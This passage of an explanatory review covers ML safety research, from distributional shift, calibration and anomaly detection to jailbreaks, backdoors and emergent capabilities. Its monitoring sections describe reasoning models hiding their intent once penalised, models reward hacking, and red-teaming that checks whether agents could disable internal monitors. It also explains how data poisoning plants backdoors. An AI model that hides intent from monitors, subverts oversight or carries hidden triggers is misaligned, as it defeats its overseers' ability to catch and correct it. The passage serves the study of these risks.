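| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because of the shift. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual wheat heads harder to pick out in a photograph. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model with some images from the test regions and gave both models the same test. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so unfamiliarity with those regions lowered the first model's score by about 14 points.

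Three training methods designed for distributional shift mostly did not help. The exception was in detecting toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. On tumours, all three methods scored lower than ordinary training, but results varied so much between training runs that the methods' ranking means little. Training on several distributions was not enough by itself, since the training data already came from many sources, including more than 200 cameras for the animal photographs.

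Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which shifts caused large drops in performance and left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. Their results show that realistic shifts can seriously harm performance, but not how often this happens. The choice fits later advice from Hendrycks and colleagues to focus benchmarks on "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than "mild" ones.

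### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Researchers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

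A model can have low calibration error without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues proposed a test of calibration under shift. Researchers would train a speech system on a standard dataset and try to make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions were poor. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large test of this kind on images, text and advertising data. For the images, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They compared an uncorrected network with several remedies, three of which appear in the table below:

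- Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data.
- Dropout makes many predictions with random parts of the network switched off and averages them.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, ten in this case, that started training from different random weights.

The table gives calibration error, in percentage points, across the distorted versions of two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand categories). The "upper quartile" is the error that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

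| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift increased, for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. On advertising data, predictions under shift were worse with it than without it. A developer who checks calibration only on familiar data could therefore be badly misled.

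Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain this, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift. But even the best method did poorly on a realistic genetics problem, where the test data mixed known types of bacteria with types absent from training. Fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

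Hendrycks and colleagues called calibration on unfamiliar data the greater challenge. They also wanted to extend calibration from single labels to free-form answers, so that a model could output, for example, a 60% chance of one event if another happens first and 25% otherwise.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple one in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), four months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which they cited as a reason to work on the problem. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns its raw scores for the possible labels into probabilities that add up to 1. Their detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a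 sign that the input is unfamiliar or the answer is wrong.

They measured success by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
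| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier's average confidence on pure noise was 91%. As a probability, that is badly wrong, since noise contains no digit, but the detector still works fairly well because the classifier's confidence is usually even higher on real digits. Blogs were the hardest case, probably because their style is close to that of newspapers.

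A detector with an AUROC of 90% or more can still raise many false alarms, because anomalies are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary inputs. It will catch 9 anomalies and raise 999 false alarms, and operators will soon ignore the alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore asked for detectors that miss few anomalies and raise few false alarms. They compared future operators of AI systems to staff at nuclear power plants and in air traffic control, who also need to know where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous. They also wanted to use these detectors against malicious users, whose newest strategies are the hardest to recognise.

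Progress was slow. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still nontrivial to beat. That year, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise as anomalous.

### Black Swans and competent errors

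"Black Swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's name for a rare, extreme and unexpected event. The 2016 examples of shift mostly involve moving a system to a new setting, such as from a factory to an office. Black Swan robustness also covers rare events in the setting where the system already operates.

Hendrycks and colleagues used stop signs as an example. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or made of lights. A car should ignore one on somebody's shirt, on an open gate, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Suppose one such oddity turns up once every million miles. A test drive of 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a fleet that covers 100 million miles a year will meet it about 100 times. If there are a thousand equally rare oddities, a car meets one every thousand miles on average, and fixing a single one removes only a thousandth of the problem.

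Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that more data would be enough to handle rare events, noting that driving systems still failed on unusual roads after training on internet data and petabytes of driving data. Importance weighting can't help with an event that never appears in the training data. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, since one failure in a million may do more harm than all the others combined.

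AI systems can also help cause extreme events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues expected more such events as systems became larger and more closely connected. They thought even human-level robustness would be too low a standard, because people had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

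They suggested testing systems in simulations with sudden, irreversible shocks, and letting models keep learning after release, although an attacker could then feed those models false data.

They also drew attention to competent errors, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. Their example was a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. If every user in the training data was flying to the company's head office, an assistant that learned "book a flight to head office" would earn exactly the same reward as one that learned to follow each user's request. The two would behave differently only when a user wanted to go elsewhere. This is not reward hacking, because the reward function was correct.

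An assistant that makes a mistake competently can do more harm than one that is confused. If it doesn't recognise the booking website, it will probably fail to book anything, whereas a skilful assistant can mistakenly spend the user's money. The skilful assistant's mistake would also be harder to detect with the methods described above, because the website looks familiar and the assistant may be right to be confident about every click.

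### Why attackers joined the list

The 2016 paper left security to other researchers. By 2021 many people were already working on adversarial robustness, but Hendrycks and colleagues still included it in their agenda because defences were lagging behind attacks and ML was increasingly used for security tasks, such as detecting intruders and malicious software. Adversarial robustness also mattered for learned rewards, which an agent can exploit much as an attacker would. By 2026 there were separate agendas for the security of AI systems, such as *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026).

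A low error rate is less reassuring when someone may attack the model. If a model fails on one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker can search for that input and use it repeatedly.

Most research on the subject used a precise definition. An image classifier is robust at an image x if it gives the correct label to every altered image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

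The left side measures the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest alteration the attacker may make. In a common version, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and many tiny changes in chosen directions can add up to a wrong answer. There are too many combinations to test one by one, so researchers either search for the worst alteration or try to prove that no allowed alteration causes a wrong answer.

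Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that a simplified problem can help progress, but warned against focusing on it too much. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Malicious software does not have to resemble a harmless program as long as the detector misses it, and someone can rotate an image to get past a copyright filter. In many studies, the attacker also had full access to the network, while a real attacker can often only send inputs and see the outputs. Defenders also have advantages that the simplified problem leaves out. For example, a self-driving car has several cameras, and an attack that fools one may leave inconsistencies between them.

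It is debatable whether accidents and attacks belong in the same category. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) note that engineering guidelines separate safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which someone deliberately exploits a weakness. But their survey covers both, as "distributional error" and "adversarial error", alongside the ordinary errors a model makes on familiar data. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of work might merge, because a system that withstands the worst an attacker can do may also withstand accidents.

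The evidence by then gave some reason for doubt. Koh and colleagues had pointed out that, even without an attacker, a model robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another. Models that handle distorted images well can still fail on a new collection of ordinary ones, and a method that improves results on a standard image dataset can consistently worsen them on satellite images.

### Models trained on images from the web

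The largest improvement in robustness to natural shifts came from a change in training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with text. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories, without training on labelled examples of them. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

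To test robustness, researchers compare a model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on variants of the same task. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes several variants, including one made up of sketches, one of other non-photographic images, and one of unaltered photographs that standard models often misclassify. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy by up to 75%, which would shrink an ordinary classifier's 40-point drop to 10 points.

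This benefit almost entirely disappeared when the researchers used CLIP to train a classifier on all of ImageNet's labelled images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found a smaller loss, with robustness still significant after further training on ImageNet. A developer who adapts a broad model to a narrow task may therefore lose some of the robustness that made it attractive.

CLIP may have succeeded because the web contains many sketches, so the "unfamiliar" test images were not unfamiliar to it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing the training images that most resembled the test images. Accuracy on sketches fell by about 11% in relative terms, and accuracy on the other tests fell by less, so close matches explain only a small part of the result. Broad data still seems to matter, because *Interpreting CLIP* found no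 such robustness in CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures.

Broad training data makes it less likely that something common in use, like the snow in the earlier example, was very rare in training. It helps less with specialised images. A version of CLIP got only 7.45% right on camera-trap photographs and 12.96% on satellite images, from the collections behind two of the WILDS tasks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that, apart from natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the paper's tests. This is further evidence that one remedy is unlikely to cover every kind of robustness.

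### Attacks on language models

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats deliberate manipulation of language models and unexpected situations as separate topics within robustness, much as the 2021 paper did. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models are not inherently more robust, and good results on fixed tests do not reliably carry over to settings that keep changing.

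The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that research on attacks has become harder since it turned to language models. They point out that even robustness to small changes in images, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Carlini worked on both this paper and the 2021 list.

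With images, researchers could say exactly what counted as an attack and whether it had succeeded. Attacks on language models are harder to define because a model should never produce certain content, whatever the input, so an attacker may type anything. Success is also harder to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but its judgments can be wrong. Some tests also count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless.

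Defences are also harder to test for language models than for image classifiers. Automated searches were better than people at finding worst-case inputs for image classifiers, so a defence that survived a strong search had passed a meaningful test. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) concludes that automatic tests probably make models look more robust than they are.

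Hendrycks and colleagues had asked researchers to look beyond small changes to images. Language models made this necessary, but researchers then lost a common measure of progress. Rando and colleagues describe the old definition, based on small changes, as a necessary but insufficient condition for robustness that still allowed researchers to compare methods.

Attackers continue to succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The total leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. But even a low success rate gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

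## Monitoring for misuse, dishonesty and backdoors

Researchers working on robustness and alignment try to build systems that won't fail, while monitoring helps operators find problems that may already exist, such as a flaw in the model or a criminal among its users. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that operators who can't tell when to override a system may defer to it too much and give up control.

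Amodei and colleagues had no category for this kind of monitoring in 2016, but two of their ideas come close. One was the trip wire, a remedy for reward hacking. Designers deliberately leave a plausible weakness in the agent's environment, monitor it, and stop the agent if it exploits the weakness. The other was detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trip wire reveals only agents that exploit that weakness, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs checks only what goes into a model. Both ideas dealt with accidents. Monitoring in the 2021 sense covers what users are trying to do, whether a model's statements reflect what it has learned, and whether someone has tampered with it.

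In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author list the objection that detecting a rogue model doesn't help if nobody can stop it by then. They also mention that better detection could make totalitarian rule easier. They argue for monitoring because prevention will sometimes fail, so any serious safety effort needs a way to notice failures early.

### Misuse and false alarms

Hendrycks and colleagues thought malicious people might eventually use ML systems for social manipulation, cyberattacks and research on new weapons. A monitor that detected such use could switch the system to a safe fallback and refer the case to a person.

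Familiar kinds of abuse are easier to detect than new ones, because developers can train a classifier on earlier cases. When a scheme is new, a detector can at best flag the request as unusual, and most unusual requests are harmless ones from toxicologists, crime novelists or curious people. Abuse also changes once developers block the familiar kinds, because malicious users then have a reason to try new methods.

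False alarms are a problem even when detecting familiar kinds of abuse, because staff who see too many stop reading carefully. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 10,000 conversations. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged conversation, checking them all takes about 840 hours a day.

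A second check makes the work manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful reviewer examines only the flagged conversations, still flags 90% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 malicious and about 100 harmless conversations, which people can read in about 15 hours.

| | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Hours to check them all |
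|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | About 10,000 | About 840 |
| Both checks | 81 | About 100 | About 15 |

With the second check, 19 malicious conversations get through each day instead of 10. Clearing 99% of the harmless conversations is also hard, because the reviewer sees only the ones that looked most suspicious. And the second check can't catch a new kind of abuse that the first one misses, because the reviewer never sees it.

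### Honesty and truth

Operators need a model's answers to reflect what it has learned, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the answers of 2021 language models did not. The models' explanations were fluent but invented, and they changed when a model was asked again. Models also sometimes gave a worse answer when they could give a better one.

Honesty here means asserting only what the model believes, where "believes" is shorthand for information the model has stored and can use. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model that has learned "Sydney" and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong. A model that has learned "Canberra" but answers "Sydney" because the user seems to expect it is dishonest. Better training data would correct the honest model but not the dishonest one, which has already learned the right answer.

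Hendrycks and his co-author treat truthfulness as a combination of accuracy, calibration and honesty. They chose to work on honesty alone, partly because making a model more accurate means making it more capable, which they did not want safety research to do.

Anyone can check an answer about Australia in an atlas, but honesty, the narrower target, is harder to measure because a test needs evidence of what the model believes. The 2021 paper suggests looking for inconsistency, since a model that gives two incompatible answers cannot believe both. That evidence is weak because the model may have no settled belief. Another approach is to look for beliefs in the numbers a network computes internally. Hendrycks and his co-author mentioned early work of this kind, along with criticism that the tools were very fragile and that researchers had goaded the models into lying.

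The best-known test from that time is *TruthfulQA*, which measures whether models answer questions truthfully. Lin, Hilton and Evans released it in September 2021, the same month as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". They chose 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a common false answer is that they get arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

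The larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models being better at learning the patterns of internet text, including popular falsehoods. On ordinary trivia questions of similar form, larger models did better. The 58% figure probably understates how truthful GPT-3 was in general, because the researchers had removed many questions that it reliably got right.

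Hendrycks and colleagues cited this result in their discussion of honesty, as evidence that larger models produce more misconceptions. But a model that repeats a popular myth may be accurately reporting what it has learned, so the result is weak evidence about honesty.

The trend did not last. When OpenAI published GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining alone, but much better after training on human feedback. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested honesty separately by first asking a model neutrally to establish what it believed, then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a developer relying on TruthfulQA would have missed.

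### Backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only in circumstances an attacker has chosen. The 2021 paper gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. It works normally until somebody wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then it lets that person in. Hendrycks and colleagues were especially concerned about agents and language models, where a trigger could start a series of destructive actions.

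Training fits a model to its examples, and it fits false patterns as readily as true ones. Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, in which some training examples consistently pair an unusual signal with the wrong response. The model can learn that pairing while still learning normal behavior from the rest of the data, so it scores well on ordinary tests, in which the signal never appears. An attacker with access to the finished model could also alter its weights directly.

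An attacker plants a backdoor before a model is released, so developers have a chance to find it first. The adversarial examples discussed under Adversarial Robustness are instead inputs that someone crafts for a model already in use.

Two common practices in machine learning increase the danger of backdoors. Developers train models on text, images and code collected from public websites, to which anybody can contribute, and nobody reads all of it. Developers also increasingly adapt the same few pretrained models, so one successful attack on a pretrained model could reach every product built on it, including those of companies that checked their own data carefully. GPT-3 and its successors made this arrangement common, which helps explain why backdoors were on the list in 2021 and not in 2016.

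Hendrycks and colleagues proposed detectors for backdoors and poisoned data, and ways to clean a compromised model. They also proposed contests in which some researchers plant flaws and others search for them. Like the trip wire, a planted flaw is a deliberate weakness, but it tests the detector rather than the agent. Because researchers know what they hid, they can count how often a method finds it.

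Hendrycks and his co-author also saw a more speculative use for such contests, since finding backdoors could be practice for detecting a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. They acknowledged that most existing backdoors only made a classifier give the wrong label, and that a system's own hidden tendencies might look nothing like a flaw that a person inserted. A method that won every contest could still miss those tendencies. More hopefully, they suggested that people might simply read an AI system's bad intentions in its train of thought.

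### Interpretability without a heading

Interpretability, also called transparency, is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. It could help with honesty and backdoors, but it has no heading in the 2021 paper. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that the paper names specific problems, such as making models honest and detecting emergent functionality, instead of calling broadly for interpretability, because these problems are more tractable and more neglected.

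In the later post, Hendrycks and his co-author gave the scores behind this judgement. They gave transparency three points for importance, the same as the three monitoring problems in the 2021 paper, but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. The field already had a large community, and DARPA, a US military research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without getting solid results. Transparency research also had no measure of progress, and it had not reached one of its goals, which was to find a special function that another person had implanted in a model. Researchers who work on backdoors pursue that goal directly and can count their successes.

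They also doubted that a full explanation of a model would be usable. A model has many millions of neurons, and the label for just one might be "detects whiskers at 21 to 24 degrees" followed by two unrelated things. People can't explain how they recognise a face, and what a model does may be just as hard to put into words.

One argument for the broader call is that any list covers only the hazards somebody thought to include. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledged that successful transparency tools would let a person predict how a model will behave without testing it. Such tools could reveal deception, backdoors and unknown abilities. The narrower problems may also depend on the broad one. If honesty means that a model's statements match its beliefs, researchers checking a model's honesty need some way to learn its beliefs besides asking it.

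Later developments partly support both sides. The internal method that developers have most clearly adopted is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes in the numbers a network computes as it works and estimates, for example, whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes probes as a practical part of the safety systems around leading models, because they need little computation for the protection they give. But in Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time, though the company sells interpretability tools.

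Probes show that a model's internals contain information worth monitoring, which supports the broader call. But a probe explains very little, because it tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance, much like the specific tasks in the 2021 paper. *Rogue AI agents* adds that any such method should have to be shown to make people safer than watching the model's behaviour alone. Showing that researchers can interpret something inside a model is not enough to establish this.

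### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In the 2021 paper's scenario, detectors would warn human operators. AI agents now produce far more work than people can read, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their companies. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

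Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model reading this text could detect when another model was exploiting loopholes. When OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. Using a monitor's findings as a training signal is therefore risky.

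Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers never penalise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing down its steps, which monitors then cannot read, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, as do models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

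This is a good reason to have other kinds of monitor as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

1. activation probes
2. a reviewer based on a language model
3. an investigative agent
4. an automated investigation

The probes run on every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, and *Rogue AI agents* notes that they pass worrying signals on for deeper investigation. As with the two checks in the misuse calculation, a test that uses few resources covers everything, and a more resource-intensive one examines what it flags.

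A monitor cannot catch activity it does not cover. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week test of OpenAI's system as it stood in July 2026. They mainly estimated how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and examined whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it, and they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and check claims that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating without permission, and are themselves trustworthy. The last claim needs checking because a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its faults.

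Monitoring has also found problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, approved of the pause but warned that this approach works only if developers find the underlying problem. A developer who keeps patching individual failures may end up with a model that passes every test but still has the original fault.

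Users of publicly available models provide evidence of the models' failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models study how people respond to a model's answers to detect and identify problems. This can reveal novel hazards, which are difficult to find mainly because nobody has thought to look for them. It is less promising for misuse, because a malicious user who gets what they want has no reason to complain.

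People outside AI companies still learn mainly what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, set out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports of cases from the previous six months.

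## Emergent capabilities

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their list included new problems stemming from recent progress, but they named only one, "emergent capabilities from massive pretrained models". They discussed it next to backdoors because in both cases a model can do something its developers don't know about. Unlike backdoors, which someone plants, emergent capabilities come from ordinary training.

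Developers of early models rarely had to search for unexpected capabilities. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can do little more than classify digits. A language model trained on much of the internet might be able to translate Welsh or explain how to pick a lock, even though its developers didn't choose those abilities individually. In his comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks recalled that it took about a year to reorient after GPT-3, and that the paper would have been far more confused if he and his colleagues had written it a year earlier.

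### Three meanings of "emergent"

People call an ability emergent for at least three reasons:

- Larger models have it and smaller ones of the same kind lack it.
- The designers did not foresee it.
- Users discovered it only after the model's release.

The usual technical definition, given in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), is that an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The paper adapts the general idea from Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2021 list, and traces it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

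An ability can fit one of these meanings but not another. A developer might correctly predict that the next model will be able to do long division, and an ability shared by models of every size might go unnoticed for months. The three examples in the 2021 paper don't all support the same meaning.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on ten arithmetic tasks, with 2,000 problems per task and some worked examples in the prompt. Only exact answers counted as correct.

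| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half right | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | About half right | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 9–10% |

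The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which also suggests it was attempting the calculation.

GPT-3's arithmetic results are good evidence that model size matters, although OpenAI tested no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results can't show how abruptly the ability appeared. They are weaker evidence that the ability was unforeseen. Nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to do arithmetic, but OpenAI wrote ten tests for it, which suggests that someone there thought the model might have the ability.

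In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They used half of the possible equations for training and the rest for testing. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network was almost perfect on the training equations. It showed very little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000, and became almost perfect on them only near step 1,000,000.

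The network's size stayed fixed, so grokking is not evidence about the effects of size. It does support the worry that capabilities are hard to predict, because a developer who stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues saw the long delay mainly when they gave the network barely enough data to learn the pattern. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together, so it is unclear how often developers should expect such delays in models trained on huge amounts of text.

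**The "Unreal Engine" prompt.** OpenAI released CLIP, which matches images with text, on 5 January 2021. CLIP can't generate images, but *Alien Dreams*, the blog post that the 2021 paper cites, says people took only a day to work out how to steer separate image generators with it. Months later, a member of an online forum discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a request made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP's training data probably included many game images with that phrase in the caption. A post by arankomatsuzaki (2021) shows that the trick had a name by 31 May.

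This example supports the third meaning, discovery after release, but gives no evidence about size. It also shows a limit of testing before release. The ability came from CLIP and an image generator working together, so OpenAI could not have found it by testing CLIP alone.

### The argument for searching models

The 2021 paper's argument has roughly this form:

1. Models gain abilities that their developers fail to predict.
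2. Some of those abilities will be dangerous.
3. Developers can't guard against an ability they don't know about.
4. They should therefore search a model for dangerous abilities before they release it.

Evidence that capabilities can emerge unpredictably grew after 2021. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models performed at chance level until they reached a certain size, then well above it. In one test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed it, OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, once it had 540 billion parameters, which showed that experts who had studied the failure closely had misjudged what more scale would do.

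A smaller model can have abilities that a larger one lacks. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A developer therefore can't assume that a small new model lacks a dangerous ability just because a larger, older model lacked it.

In 2021 there was less evidence that emergent capabilities would be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated emergence with arithmetic and better-looking images, while their dangerous examples, such as instructions for building bombs, were predictions about future models. Wei and colleagues found that not all known harms increased with model size. Larger models were more likely to memorise their training data but did better on one test of gender bias. Hendrycks and Mazeika later extended the concern from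 capabilities to goals, arguing that a loss of control becomes more likely if either can emerge spontaneously.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

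chance of a correct answer = p⁵

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model's per-token accuracy improves by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But the chance of a fully correct answer rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and by 26 in the last. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, the chance is about one in a million at a per-token accuracy of 0.5 and 12% at 0.9.

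Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 2,000 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting, the sudden improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

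Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, as in the table above. The other was a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as most probable, and nothing otherwise. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

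Researchers have also deliberately made an ability appear to emerge. Networks that compressed and rebuilt small photographs got steadily better with size. But when the researchers counted only the rebuilt images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

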